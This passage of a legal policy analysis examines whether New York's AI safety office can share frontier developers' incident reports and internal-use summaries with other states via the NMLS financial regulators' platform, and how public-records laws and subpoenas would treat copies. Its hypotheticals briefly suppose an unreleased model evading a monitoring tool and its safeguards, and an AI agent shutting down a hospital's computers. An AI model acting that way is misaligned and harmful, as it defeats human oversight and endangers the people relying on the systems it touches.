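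The section then lets DIGIT consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. It gives three examples: information from after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and copies of developers' frontier AI frameworks. The second example seems to help Narayan's case, but its meaning is uncertain.

"Sharing" could be a verb, in which case DIGIT may require developers to share their safety plans and protocols. It could also describe the plans, which would then be plans for sharing information. Or the comma before "sharing" might be a mistake, in which case the first two examples merge into plans and protocols for sharing information after a critical safety incident.

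None of these readings gives DIGIT a new power to send reports to other states. All three examples illustrate requirements to report or publish information, which would fall on developers. At most, DIGIT could ask developers to describe how they would share information after an incident, and perhaps which states they would contact. Narayan's plan has firmer support in the plain power to implement the Act.

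DIGIT could still use its power to add requirements to have developers mark the trade secrets in each filing, or supply a second version written for other governments. Either step would make each decision faster. DIGIT could also require developers to publish some facts about an incident, which would reach officials in every state without a confidential channel, although the public would see them too.

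### When New York needs a formal rule

DFS must follow the State Administrative Procedure Act when it makes rules, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 304-A* (2014). The Act requires DFS to publish a notice in the State Register, the state's official bulletin, and let the public comment. The notice must normally appear at least 60 days before DFS adopts the rule, according to Justia's *Rule Making Procedure* (2022). If DFS published the notice on 6 January 2027, it could adopt the rule no earlier than 7 March.

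An agency cannot avoid this procedure by calling a rule something else. The procedure act, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a rule broadly, to include any agency statement "of general applicability that implements or applies law". The definition excludes statements about internal management that do not directly and significantly affect the public, and policy statements that only explain the law and have no legal effect of their own.

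Courts look at how an agency applies its policy. The state comptroller's unclaimed funds office once required property owners to notarise their agreements with "finders", businesses that help people recover lost assets, although the governing statute did not require this. In *Matter of HD Servs., LLC v New York State Comptroller* (2008), Presiding Justice Cardona upheld a ruling that the office had made a rule without following the procedure. The court noted that the office applied its policy regardless of the circumstances of the individual case, and did not need to decide whether notarisation was a good idea.

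DFS's predecessor, the Banking Department, made a similar mistake. It began to count mortgage bankers' income from selling and servicing loans when it calculated their fees, but it never adopted the new policy as a formal rule. *Appellate Court Decision Invalidates Assessments Levied on New York Licensed Mortgage Bankers*, an account of the 2012 decision by the law firm McGlinchey, explains that the department could not enforce the assessment for this reason, even though the court did not find it arbitrary.

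Both agencies had imposed something on private parties. A policy on sharing reports would require nothing of developers, so DIGIT could argue that it is only a matter between governments. But automatic sharing would send a developer's confidential information to dozens of agencies under a fixed policy with no exceptions, which is hard to describe as internal management. Signing identical agreements with every state would not help much if the agreements together had the same effect.

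A DFS regulation generally requires the firms it regulates to get written approval before they disclose confidential supervisory information (Justia, *Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information*, 2024). That regulation binds the firms, so it does not show that DFS needs a regulation for its own decisions about sharing.

No court has applied these principles to the RAISE Act. The likely requirements for each step are as follows.

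| What New York wants to do | What it probably needs |
|---|---|
| Send one incident report to one state after reviewing it | A decision by DIGIT |
| Send summaries to named officials in other states | A confidentiality agreement with each state and a decision on each summary |
| Give DIGIT's staff a flexible checklist for these decisions | An internal policy |
| Send every filing to every participating state automatically | A formal rule, which might still conflict with section 1422 |
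| Make developers supply a version for other governments | A formal rule |

A formal rule on automatic sharing would satisfy the procedure act, but a regulation cannot override a statute. If section 1422 requires DIGIT to exercise judgement, or to restrict who reads a summary, DIGIT must still do so after adopting the rule.

### How far New York can go without a new statute

Narayan's claim is mostly right about sending reports. From 1 January 2027, DIGIT can probably send an incident report to another state as soon as someone there needs it, without a new statute or regulation. It can probably send internal-use summaries too, if it chooses the readers carefully and gets written promises from their agencies. Only its authority to share everything automatically is seriously doubtful, and Narayan's goal does not require that. If DIGIT usually approved requests after a short review, other states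 would receive nearly the same information as they would through automatic sharing.

Leaving "governmental entities" undefined creates some legal risk. A developer might not learn that DIGIT had shared its report until afterwards, when a court could do little to make the information secret again. The first lawsuit may well therefore challenge a published policy or agreement before DIGIT shares any report. DIGIT could reduce the risk by adopting a regulation that defines the phrase to include other states' agencies. A court could still disagree with the definition, but developers would have had a chance to object before it took effect.

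The legislature could settle the matter by adding a few words, such as "of this or any other state", perhaps in the second RAISE bill. Asking for the change carries a small risk, because if lawmakers considered it and dropped it, a developer could cite their decision as evidence that the original Act never applied beyond New York.

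## The platform state financial regulators already share

DIGIT could telephone another state about one urgent incident, but sharing confidential summaries every quarter with officials in dozens of states requires a system with accounts, permissions and a record of who read what. DFS and financial regulators in every other state already use NMLS, so it best fits Narayan's description of the platform. NMLS also includes the State Examination System (SES), a tool for confidential supervisory work.

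### Who owns NMLS and who uses it

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), a nonprofit founded in 1902, owns NMLS. CSBS's members are the public agencies that charter and supervise state banks, along with some of the bankers. CSBS runs the system through a subsidiary, State Regulatory Registry LLC (SRR), which it formed for that purpose in 2006, according to CSBS's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

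State regulators hold the voting seats on SRR's board of managers, which is responsible for all development, operations and policy. According to the NMLS website, a committee of 11 state regulators handles policies on the system's use. Public officials therefore largely control the platform, although a private body owns it. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* lists no New York official on SRR's board for 2026, so DFS would be asking other states' regulators for permission.

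Mortgage regulators started NMLS because the number and variety of people selling home loans had grown, according to the Virginia Bureau of Financial Institutions' *Report on the 2025 Operations of the State Regulatory Registry LLC* (2026). NMLS went live in January 2008 with seven states. Later that year Congress passed the SAFE Act, which requires everyone who arranges home loans for a living to hold a state licence or federal registration through NMLS.

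Today 67 state and territorial agencies use NMLS. CSBS reports that in 2025 the system held records for more than 550,000 licensed or registered individuals, over 34,700 state-licensed companies and another 7,500 federally registered companies. The licences cover 98 kinds of financial activity, including debt collection and money transmission.

That growth gives Narayan's idea some support. Virginia's statute still defines NMLS as a mortgage licensing system, yet the state also uses it for money transmitters and student loan servicers. Regulators have been willing to use the platform beyond its original purpose. But all 98 activities are financial, and training an AI model is not, so DIGIT would be asking for a use further from that purpose than any before it.

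The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) moved its licensing to NMLS in stages. Its *DFS Superintendent Vullo Announces Next Phase of Expanded Participation* (2017) describes a plan to use the system for every financial company in the state that does not take deposits. The last phase began on 1 October 2018 with check cashers and virtual currency businesses, according to the law firm Orrick's *NYDFS adds check cashing and virtual currency businesses to nationwide licensing system* (2018). NMLS's *Company Licenses* also lists New York licenses for mortgage bankers, student loan servicers and budget planners. DFS therefore has years of experience with the platform, but the staff with that experience work on lending and payments, not AI.

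### How a filing reaches other states

Suppose a money transmitter, a company that sends money on its customers' behalf, wants to operate in New York and Ohio. It fills in one standard application in NMLS and submits it to both states. Each state's regulator, not NMLS, reviews the application and makes its own decision. The company updates its record when its details change and renews its licences every year. Anyone can look up those licences, and any regulatory action against the company, on the NMLS Consumer Access website.

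Some filings do not appear on that website. Money services businesses, which include money transmitters, file a confidential report that all state regulators can see, according to NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing*. SRR publishes only totals that do not reveal any one company's figures.

A money transmitter's report is the NMLS filing most like an internal-use summary, because a company submits confidential information about itself that regulators in other states can read. However, every state regulator can see the transmitter's report automatically, whereas the RAISE Act gives DIGIT discretion over sharing each summary and requires it to restrict who reads one. NMLS also relies on a federal law that covers sharing with officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. An AI safety official does not clearly qualify, which affects both access to a shared report and its legal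 protection.

NMLS has some of the controls that DIGIT would want. CSBS has introduced identity checks to protect sensitive data and meet federal requirements for access to criminal records. SRR sells subscriptions for two-factor login, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Federal security standards call for logs of user activity, so the system presumably keeps them. For each summary, DIGIT would also need a separate log that its own staff could inspect.

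It would also need to keep legal control of the documents. Under CSBS's *Privacy Notice*, an agency controls the personal information that someone submits to it through NMLS. This supports the argument that CSBS would only be hosting New York's files. But the notice doesn't cover material such as a description of how a model evaded its safeguards, so a contract between DFS and SRR would have to extend the same principle to safety reports.

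### Licensing records and examination files

SRR built SES for examining companies rather than licensing them. In an examination, regulators inspect a company's records and ask questions, often about matters the company would not want competitors to see. Before SES, states and companies did much of this by e-mail. CSBS's *State Financial Regulators Launch Nationwide Technology Platform to Examine Fintechs*, which announced the national launch in 2020, described SES as the first system to bring state regulators and companies onto the same platform for supervision.

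A company joins when a regulator invites it, shortly before its first examination or consumer complaint, according to ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors. The company and the regulator then exchange documents and messages in SES. Another state can take part in the examination, accept the results in place of its own, or use them as a starting point. By the end of 2025, regulators had carried out nearly 9,000 supervisory activities this way.

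CSBS's *State Examination System* lists 51 agencies as users, including DFS, from 47 states and the District of Columbia. Montana, Wisconsin and Wyoming are missing, so DIGIT would need another way to reach those three states if it wanted to share reports nationwide.

SES would suit an internal-use summary better than the licensing side of NMLS. A summary is confidential, may run to several pages and may raise questions, so it is much more like an examination file than a licence application. An Ohio official who did not understand a developer's claim that its model was low-risk could ask DIGIT about it, and the answer could be stored with the summary.

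Incident reports are harder to fit into NMLS. In a reminder about cybersecurity, the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions told its licensees that they could not report a data breach through NMLS and should e-mail the department instead. If NMLS has no form for a breach at a mortgage lender, it is unlikely to have one for a critical safety incident at an AI company.

SES has a feature for consumer complaints, which 25 state agencies had used for 8,700 complaints by the end of 2025. Each complaint file concerns one event at one company, so SRR could perhaps adapt the feature for incident reports. But some AI incidents, unlike consumer complaints, can't wait until an official next logs in, so DIGIT would want the system to send an urgent alert and should probably telephone as well.

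The bigger difficulty with SES is how freely it shares information. Its listed features include automatic approval for detailed access to other agencies' examinations. CSBS's *Networked Supervision* describes a move from one-to-one contact to sharing information "instantly and with all regulator stakeholders simultaneously". That makes sense for a mortgage lender licensed in 30 states, since each state has a reason to read the file, but it is close to the opposite of what the RAISE Act requires for internal-use summaries. DIGIT would need files to stay closed until it opens them to particular people.

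### One summary, from New York to Ohio

Suppose a large developer sends DIGIT its summary for the first quarter of 2027 on 31 March, and DIGIT wants an official in Ohio to read it. The table shows the route the document would take.

| Step | What exists | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The developer files the summary | DIGIT's legal duty to provide a confidential way to submit it | Nothing |
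| DIGIT decides whether to share it | Discretion under section 1422 | A review procedure and an agreement with Ohio |
| DIGIT uploads it to SES | DFS's membership of SES | SRR's consent, accounts for DIGIT, a record for the developer and a file type for summaries |
| SES controls who can open it | Accounts for financial regulators | Files that stay closed except to named readers |
| The Ohio official reads it | Access for Ohio's Division of Financial Institutions | Access for officials who do not regulate finance |
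| DIGIT checks who has read it | Probably a general activity log | A log for each document that DIGIT can inspect |

New York will have the summary and probably the power to send it, and Ohio's financial regulator already uses SES. Most of what is missing concerns how the summary would get from New York to that regulator.

A staff member could upload about 40 summaries a year to SES by hand, so DIGIT's RAISE Portal does not need an automatic connection.

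Before the platform could hold the summary, SRR would need to create a separate record for each developer, without implying that the developer holds a licence or that Ohio regulates it. A company's record in NMLS normally begins with an application for a financial licence, which an AI developer has no reason to make. A technology group might own a payments business that already has a record, but attaching the summary to that record would show an AI safety document to people who examine money transmitters.

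The new file type could be fairly simple. It would need to record the developer's name, the period the summary covers, which passages contain trade secrets, who may read it and when their access ends. It should also let DIGIT replace a summary that contains an error and alert everyone who read the earlier version. DIGIT could avoid this work by entering the summary as an ordinary examination, but that would misdescribe the document and might trigger the automatic approval that opens examinations to other agencies.

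### The right reader may have no account

Almost every agency on the SES list is a financial regulator, so the officials who would act on a warning about an AI model may have no account. In California, for example, the financial regulator uses SES, but critical safety incident reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is not on the list.

South Carolina offers a partial precedent for bringing in other kinds of agency. Its attorney general takes part in a multistate agreement on licensing money services businesses, according to CSBS's annual report. But that office joined as a participant in financial licensing, while DIGIT would be asking SRR to admit offices with no such role.

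If SRR refused, Ohio's financial regulator could download the summary and pass it to the attorney general. This would need no new accounts, but DIGIT could no longer see who had read the document once it left SES. The financial regulator would also control access to information on a subject it does not oversee. It would be better to give a few named officials accounts limited to AI reports, so that they could not browse mortgage examinations.

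### Getting the operator to agree

SRR has no evident duty to carry AI safety reports. Its board would have to agree, and the policy committee would probably have to write rules on who may upload and read them. The members might like the idea, since CSBS exists partly to help states share information and defend their authority. They might also worry about taking on politically contentious work that has little to do with finance, or about a leak damaging trust in the whole platform, which banks and lenders also have reason to care about.

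The contract between DFS and SRR would need to settle several matters that financial regulators may never have had to consider:

- whether SRR's staff can open a report
- how quickly SRR must tell DIGIT about a suspected breach
- whether a reader can download or print a report
- when SRR deletes its copies, including backups
- what happens if somebody serves SRR with a subpoena for a report

Sharing would also require agreements with the receiving states. Regulators spend months, sometimes years, setting up arrangements for sharing confidential information, according to CSBS's *How State and Federal Regulators Share Information* (2024). DFS's existing agreements with other financial regulators could serve as models, but an agreement about mortgage examinations would not automatically cover a report on an AI model, and many of those who should receive the report would not have signed the agreement.

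SRR's programmers also have other work. By the end of 2025 CSBS had finished two of six phases in a programme to modernise NMLS, and it expects to complete the current technology upgrades by the end of 2029. CSBS is also still developing SES, and in 2025, five years after its national launch, added a workflow for examiners of money services businesses. Even with everyone's support, DIGIT is unlikely to have a purpose-built file type ready when the first summaries arrive in 2027.

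### Who would pay

Funding looks like a smaller obstacle. According to CSBS's accounts, NMLS brought in $74.1 million in processing fees in 2025, and the direct cost of operating NMLS and SES was $23.6 million. CSBS also paid staff salaries and other overheads, but still ended the year with a $15.7 million surplus.

Those fees come from people and companies that need financial licences. SRR raised them in March 2025 for the first time since the system began, and a mortgage broker could fairly object to paying for the oversight of AI laboratories. A better source would be the assessments that the RAISE Act imposes on large frontier developers to cover the cost of running the scheme. DFS's lawyers would have to confirm that the department can spend this money on a platform outside the department.

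SRR recorded $2.7 million in development costs for improvements to SES in 2025, which gives a rough idea of what the AI additions might cost. If the additions cost the same and ten large developers split the bill equally, each would pay $270,000, or about 0.05 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that could count as a large developer. The real cost should be lower, since one restricted file type is presumably a smaller job than a year of improvements to the whole system, although storing very sensitive material safely could raise it.

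### How secure the platform is

NMLS has a good recent record on security and privacy. Virginia law requires the state's financial regulator to report each year on how NMLS protects personal information, and the Virginia Bureau of Financial Institutions found no material security or privacy problems in 2025. CSBS completed an audit of cybersecurity risks across the organisation with no significant issues. NMLS also kept its federal authorisation to operate, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) grants under an information security law.

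This evidence is useful but limited. Virginia published only the audit's conclusion, so other states cannot see what the auditors tested. The bureau's report also does not discuss SES separately. CSBS calls SES a component of NMLS, and the federal authorisation may well cover both, but DIGIT should confirm that before uploading anything.

The authorisation also gives less assurance than it used to, because the agency behind it has had security problems of its own. In October 2025 the CFPB's inspector general found the bureau's information security programme ineffective and lowered its rating from level 4 to level 2, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The bureau had let authorisations lapse on many of its systems and accepted risks without a documented analysis. The CFPB Office of Inspector General's *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB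 Systems* (2026) adds that one of the three systems its auditors had chosen to test was operating without authorisation. New York should therefore commission its own security review, although these findings do not show a weakness in NMLS.

Federal rules on NMLS are designed for the data it normally holds. CFPB's *§ 1008.305 Data security* requires CSBS to run background checks on anyone who can see loan originators' Social Security numbers, fingerprints or credit reports. A technician who could see only AI safety reports would not need one under that rule. The rule also requires CSBS to follow a suitable security policy and notify affected parties of a breach. DFS could include both requirements in its contract, along with background checks for everyone who has access to the reports.

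CSBS (2025) also permits outside researchers to look for security flaws in the NMLS and SES websites, but its policy excludes automated scanning, brute-force password guessing, and deception of staff. Those limits are sensible for a live system, but real attackers will ignore them, so DIGIT would need a review that tests such methods under controlled conditions.

Any organisation that gathers confidential filings from the whole country is an attractive target for attackers. In June 2026 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which serves state regulators and keeps databases of filings from insurers in all 50 states, discovered unauthorised access to some of its business software. When it disclosed the intrusion six days later, it could not yet confirm what information was affected, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Cybersecurity Incident at the National Association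 of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC)*. The NAIC is separate from CSBS, and the breach is not evidence about NMLS.

### Whether AI safety reports belong there

NMLS already protects information that criminals want, such as fingerprints and credit reports, and a theft could harm hundreds of thousands of people. An internal-use summary presents a different danger, because one document might help a hostile government or a skilled hacker understand how to defeat a model's safeguards. Such attackers may be more patient and better funded than identity thieves, and they may have capable AI models of their own.

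The harm from a leak would depend on what developers write in their reports. A four-field incident report or a two-paragraph summary might reveal little that an attacker could use. A detailed account of an unreleased model's hacking ability, and of the conditions under which its safeguards failed, would be much more dangerous. That kind of report would also help another state most, so the case for sharing it is stronger too.

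The number of readers matters as much as the quality of the software. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. If all 51 agencies on the SES list had five readers each, there would be 255 accounts, and the chance of at least one being compromised would be 1 − 0.995^255, or about 72 per cent. With 20 readers in total, it would be about 10 per cent. The true rate could be much lower, and one weakness could expose many accounts at once, but a shorter list of readers would still be safer.

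DIGIT could reduce the danger further by encrypting each summary before uploading it and giving the keys only to approved readers. Someone with a stolen SES password, or a CSBS employee without a key, would then be unable to read the file. But every receiving office would have to manage its keys properly, and a small state agency that lost one might be unable to open a report during an emergency.

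For the most sensitive summaries, DIGIT could keep them on a New York server and use SES only to tell approved officials that they exist. Officials would log in to New York's system to read them, and DIGIT could withdraw their access at any time. This would require fewer changes to SES and leave less there for an intruder to steal. But New York would have to build and staff much of the secure channel itself, losing much of the convenience of using an existing platform.

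## Whether reports stay confidential in another state

Once a report reaches another state, a journalist or competitor can request it under that state's public records law, and a person suing the developer can ask a court to order its release. Narayan's article presents the financial platform as a "secure channel" for confidential documents, but while encryption and restricted accounts can keep intruders out, they do not prevent disclosure that the law requires.

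### What New York protects at home

Section 1422, as the New York State Senate publishes it, contains two exemptions from FOIL. Subdivision 6 exempts the incident reports that DIGIT receives, as well as reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Subdivision 5 exempts "any report transmitted" from DIGIT to another governmental entity, so a copy held by the state attorney general, for example, is also exempt.

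An exemption lets an agency refuse a request for a document but does not forbid the agency to release it. The Act also requires DIGIT to take all reasonable precautions against unauthorised access to internal-use summaries. An incident report unconnected with internal use is protected only by the exemption.

From 2028, DIGIT must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, as Bot Mutiny noted. The Act requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders, but not to publish it. However, neither exemption covers the report, so a journalist could request it under FOIL.

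### The wrong section number

Subdivision 6 describes the exempt internal-use reports as those made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". On a literal reading, no such reports exist, because section 1421 covers frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The duty to send summaries to DIGIT is in section 1422(2).

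The mistake probably comes from adapting California's law. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), one section contains the rules on frameworks and transparency reports as well as the duty to send summaries, and the exemption correctly refers to that section. New York's drafters moved the duty to a different section but seem not to have updated the exemption's reference. The New York State Senate's text of the January 2026 bill has the same wording, so the error predates the law's publication.

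A journalist could argue that subdivision 6 therefore does not exempt the summaries, but the argument would probably fail. Accepting it would leave this part of the exemption with nothing to protect, even though the Act requires DIGIT to let developers submit summaries confidentially. The argument is still worth making because New York courts read FOIL exemptions narrowly.

The words also allow a more sensible reading, in which "pursuant to section 1421" describes the assessments, not the report. Section 1421 requires each large developer to follow a framework that covers the assessment of risk from internal use. A developer that assesses a model under its framework is therefore acting pursuant to section 1421, and the summary covers that assessment. This reading would exclude only assessments that a developer makes outside its framework.

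DIGIT could also rely on subdivision 5 as a second defence, since it has no faulty cross-reference. If DIGIT sent a summary to the attorney general, it could argue that the summary had become a "report transmitted". The journalist could reply that the same subdivision mentions "reports" and "summaries" separately. But section 1422(2) refers to "reports related to internal use", which must include the summaries, so the Act does not use the two words consistently.

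The error probably does little harm inside New York. It could cause more trouble in other states, because some of their protections depend on whether New York could itself keep the document secret. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting one section number, perhaps in the second RAISE bill.

### How three other states would treat a copy

New York's exemptions apply only to FOIL requests, so an agency in California, Illinois or Utah would need an exemption in its own state's law.

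**California.** The public has a presumptive right to see "any record created or maintained by a public agency" that relates to public business, according to a court decision quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A report from New York would be a record that a California agency maintains, even if the agency didn't create it.

SB 53 has its own exemption. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it covers incident reports submitted to California's Office of Emergency Services "pursuant to this section" and internal-use reports made under California's law. A developer would have written DIGIT's copy to comply with New York's law instead.

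California could argue that releasing the New York copy would defeat the purpose of the exemption, since the developer will often have filed much the same document in both states. A California Legislature analysis of the bill supports this argument. According to the analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries.

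But California may not yet have its own report of the incident. Its deadline for incident reports is 12 days longer than New York's, so the Office of Emergency Services could hold New York's report for that long before receiving its own. Journalists are likely to be most interested during that period.

The office could also use California's general exemptions. The records law, as published on the legislative database LegiPlex, protects intelligence information, security procedures and investigation records of the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services. California has since renumbered the law, but LegiScan's *CA AB473* shows that the new sections continue the old ones. A warning that a model had learned to break into power stations might well count as intelligence information, but it would be harder to argue that a routine summary reporting little risk does.

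California's other exemptions would help less. The exemption for material "obtained in confidence" covers things such as market and crop reports. The state's financial regulators would be best able to keep New York's report secret because they have a broader exemption for information they receive in confidence, but they may have the least use for the report. A developer could claim California's legal privilege for trade secrets, but it might not cover a whole summary.

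California has a clearer rule for records it sends out. Under another provision on Counsel Stack, an agency can still withhold a record after giving it to a government agency that agrees to treat it as confidential. The rule only preserves an exemption California already has, so it does not create one for a report from New York.

**Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects incident reports better. It exempts from public disclosure "any report of a critical safety incident submitted to the Agency" (the state's emergency-management and homeland-security agency) or to the attorney general. The exemption does not require the developer to have filed the report under Illinois law, so it probably covers a report that DIGIT forwards.

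The exemption for internal-use reports is narrower because it covers only reports made under the Illinois reporting duty. The incident exemption names only two recipients. If DIGIT sent an incident report to the Illinois financial regulator through NMLS, the regulator could not clearly use the exemption until it passed the report to one of those two offices, and even then its own copy might not be exempt.

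Utah is not among the three states that AEI lists as having frontier AI laws, and it relies on general rules. In the version in force until May 2026, the Utah Code's *Protected records* (2025) protects trade secrets and commercial information only if the submitter has followed the state's procedure for claiming confidentiality. Counsel Stack's *Confidentiality claims* (2026) sets out that procedure, which requires a written claim of business confidentiality with the record. A developer that filed only with New York would have had no reason to write a claim for Utah. Utah's security exemption mainly covers the government's own property, programmes and record systems, so it fits a private company's model poorly.

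Another Utah exemption fits Narayan's plan much better. It protects records that Utah receives from a government outside the state if that government requires Utah to manage them as protected and certifies that it would not have to disclose them itself. DIGIT could attach such a certificate to each report. For a summary, the certificate would depend on New York's exemption, so the wrong section number could cause a problem.

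New York can therefore get reasonable protection in some states without a new law, by preparing its paperwork carefully. California and Illinois would need small amendments to give every forwarded report clear protection. New York may find it easier to share a summary with Utah than with either of them, even though Utah has no frontier AI law.

### The federal rule for NMLS data

States that pool financial licensing files face the same difficulty, and Congress dealt with it in the SAFE Act, the 2008 mortgage licensing law. The rule is section 5111 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, and it works in three steps:

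1. Existing legal requirements on confidentiality, and existing privileges, "shall continue to apply" to information after somebody has provided it to NMLS.
2. "All State and Federal regulatory officials with mortgage or financial services industry oversight authority" may receive the information "without the loss of privilege or the loss of confidentiality protections".
3. Nobody can obtain the protected information under a federal or state public records law. If a state's law would give it less confidentiality, the federal rule overrides that law.

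The override would protect New York's reports from another state's records law, which New York's own legislature cannot do. CFPB's *Confidentiality of information* repeats the federal rule in a regulation, and several states have copied the rule into their mortgage laws. California's version, on Public.Law, and Minnesota's, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Confidentiality*, refer only to officials who oversee the mortgage industry, so they would add no protection for an AI report.

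Section 5111 only preserves existing confidentiality, so a document with no legal protection before DIGIT uploads it would have none afterwards. The first step also applies to a "requirement" of confidentiality, and a journalist could argue that a FOIL exemption allows DIGIT to withhold a document but doesn't require it to. For a summary, DIGIT could cite its duty to limit access. It would have a weaker answer for an ordinary incident report, though a court might still accept the exemption as a confidentiality requirement.

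#### Does an AI report count as NMLS information?

Read literally, section 5111 could cover an AI safety report. It applies to "any information or material provided to" NMLS and does not limit the subject to mortgages or finance.

The next section of the U.S. Code, section 5112, gives this reading some support because it contains limits on subject matter that Congress left out of section 5111. It protects officials and the platform's operator from damages claims over good-faith mistakes, but only for information about people who hold or have sought a licence or registration through NMLS and who work in an industry that was using the system on 24 May 2018.

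But the surrounding law is about licensing financial businesses. Under the broad reading, a state could protect any confidential document, including prison inspections and police files, by uploading it to NMLS, and this would override the records laws of all the other states. A court might reasonably doubt that Congress meant to allow this. DIGIT has a respectable argument from the words of section 5111, but it should not rely on it alone.

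Even if DIGIT won that argument, AI developers would fall outside the liability protection in section 5112. The platform's operator might therefore want DFS to cover its costs if a developer sued over a leak.

Federal protection also depends on how DIGIT uses the platform. If DIGIT uploads summaries to SES, a court would have to accept that SES is part of NMLS under section 5111, as CSBS suggests by describing it as a component. If DIGIT instead kept the summaries on its own server and used SES only to send notices, it would not have provided the summaries to NMLS, and the federal rule would probably protect only the notices.

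#### Which officials could receive one?

The list of recipients is a bigger problem, because the officials most likely to act on an AI report often have no role in finance.

| Recipient | Authority over financial services | Position under section 5111 |
|---|---|---|
| State banking or lending regulator | Yes | Meets the recipient rule, though the subject is unusual |
| Attorney general who licenses some financial firms | Yes, over those firms | Probably meets it |
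| Attorney general who only sues lenders for breaking consumer law | Arguable | Uncertain |
| Emergency-management agency | No | Does not meet it |

A financial regulator qualifies because of its general authority, and section 5111 does not require every document the regulator receives to concern finance. An attorney general who sues lenders could claim to oversee them, but might struggle to show that these lawsuits make the office a financial regulator.

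DIGIT could also argue that an emergency manager's copy stays confidential because the first step protects information once somebody has provided it to NMLS, whoever holds it later. On this reading, the second step only makes clear to financial regulators that they may share the information. But Congress would have had little reason to specify the recipients if everyone else received the same protection.

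Congress had to amend section 5111 in December 2015 to add "or financial services" to a list that had mentioned only officials who oversaw the mortgage industry. Adding AI safety or emergency-management officials would probably take a similar amendment. Narayan's plan can send reports to financial regulators without one, but needs it to give clear federal protection to reports shared with those other officials, who are the most useful readers.

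### A journalist asks Utah for one summary

Suppose DIGIT shares a large developer's summary with Utah in April 2027, and a journalist requests it in May. The two-page summary describes the developer's testing method, mentions that an unreleased model twice got past a monitoring tool, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe is low.

DIGIT uploads the summary to NMLS, and Utah's financial regulator opens it there. The regulator refuses the journalist's request under section 5111, the federal provision that overrides any Utah rule giving the document less protection. The journalist could still sue, arguing that the section does not cover AI safety. If the court agreed, the regulator would have to defend its refusal under Utah law.

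The federal protection would also be less certain if the regulator had e-mailed the summary to an emergency manager. The journalist could then send the manager's office a separate request and argue that the office was not an eligible recipient.

**With only a confidentiality agreement.** This time DIGIT sends the summary directly to Utah's attorney general, who has agreed in writing to keep it secret. That promise alone cannot override Utah's records law, because an agency cannot cancel the public's rights by contract. But the agreement can require Utah to treat the summary as a protected record, and DIGIT can attach its certificate. Utah would then have a legal reason to refuse a public request for the summary.

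The journalist might still succeed. Under the Utah Code, an agency head or designee may release a protected record if the interests favouring access equal or outweigh those against it. The journalist could argue that people deserve to know about a model that evades monitoring. Utah's attorney general would probably refuse, but DIGIT would no longer control the decision.

The same agreement might protect less in a state with no exemption for records from other governments. That state's lawyers might have to review the summary line by line, remove trade secrets, and release the rest. The testing method might qualify as a trade secret, but the conclusion that the risk was low almost certainly would not.

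A member of DIGIT's staff might e-mail the summary to Utah with neither conditions nor a certificate. If the developer has made no confidentiality claim there, then based on the file alone, Utah can use neither its trade secret exemption nor its commercial information exemption. Even if Utah accepted a late claim, the commercial exemption would also require that release cause unfair competitive injury or make necessary information harder to obtain in future, and that the submitter's interest in confidentiality outweigh the public's interest in access.

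Utah might argue that New York would stop sharing if Utah released the summary, which would indeed make future information harder to obtain. But it is unclear whether the developer or DIGIT counts as the person who submitted the summary to Utah, and therefore which of them would have to make the claim. The journalist would have a good chance of getting at least part of the summary, and once it was published, secrecy in the other states would protect very little.

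DIGIT could prevent much of this with a standard cover sheet containing New York's certificate, the developer's claim of confidentiality, and a request that the other state notify DIGIT before releasing anything. DIGIT could ask developers to supply the claim when they file. It should also ask each state's lawyers to confirm in writing which exemption they would use, much as New York's Insurance Law requires before DFS shares confidential insurance material.

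With a read-only system, a Utah official could read the summary on New York's server without saving anything, so Utah might have no copy to release. The official's notes could still be a public record, though, and an official who has to act on a complicated warning will usually want to take notes. DIGIT would also probably lose the federal protection for the summary, so it would have to decide which protection to rely on.

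### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A litigant can get a document without a public records law. Suppose an AI agent shuts down an Ohio hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The RAISE Act does not give the hospital a new right to sue, but section 1424 leaves its rights under other laws in place. The hospital's lawyers could seek the incident report from the developer, DIGIT, or any other state that had received a copy.

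New York's exemptions would not determine whether a judge ordered a report's release, because they apply only to FOIL requests. The judge would have to consider whether the report was relevant and whether a privilege protected it. A judge who ordered its release could issue a protective order limiting who may read it and how they may use it.

If Section 5111 applied, it would give the developer much stronger protection. It bars parties to "any private civil action or administrative process" from subpoenaing protected information, obtaining it through discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) or using it as evidence. However, the person the information concerns, presumably the developer here, may waive a privilege that belongs to NMLS or to the CFPB's director.

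The bar on subpoenas does not mention criminal cases or civil cases brought by a government. It should not stop New York's attorney general from using a report to seek penalties against a developer, because that would not be a private action. A prosecutor in another state could also argue that the bar does not apply to a criminal investigation.

The wording could also protect more than DIGIT intends. It covers "information", so a developer might claim that once DIGIT uploaded a summary, the hospital could no longer get the same facts from the developer's own files. A court would probably resist that claim, because DIGIT could otherwise remove evidence from somebody else's lawsuit by sharing a document. But the hospital might have to spend months arguing about it.

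A confidentiality agreement would be weaker than section 5111 because it would not bind the hospital or the judge. It could still require the Ohio agency to tell DIGIT and the developer about a subpoena within, say, two working days, and to ask for a protective order before handing anything over. Without an agreement, Ohio might have no duty to tell either of them, and the developer might not learn that Ohio had the report until the hospital's lawyers quoted it.

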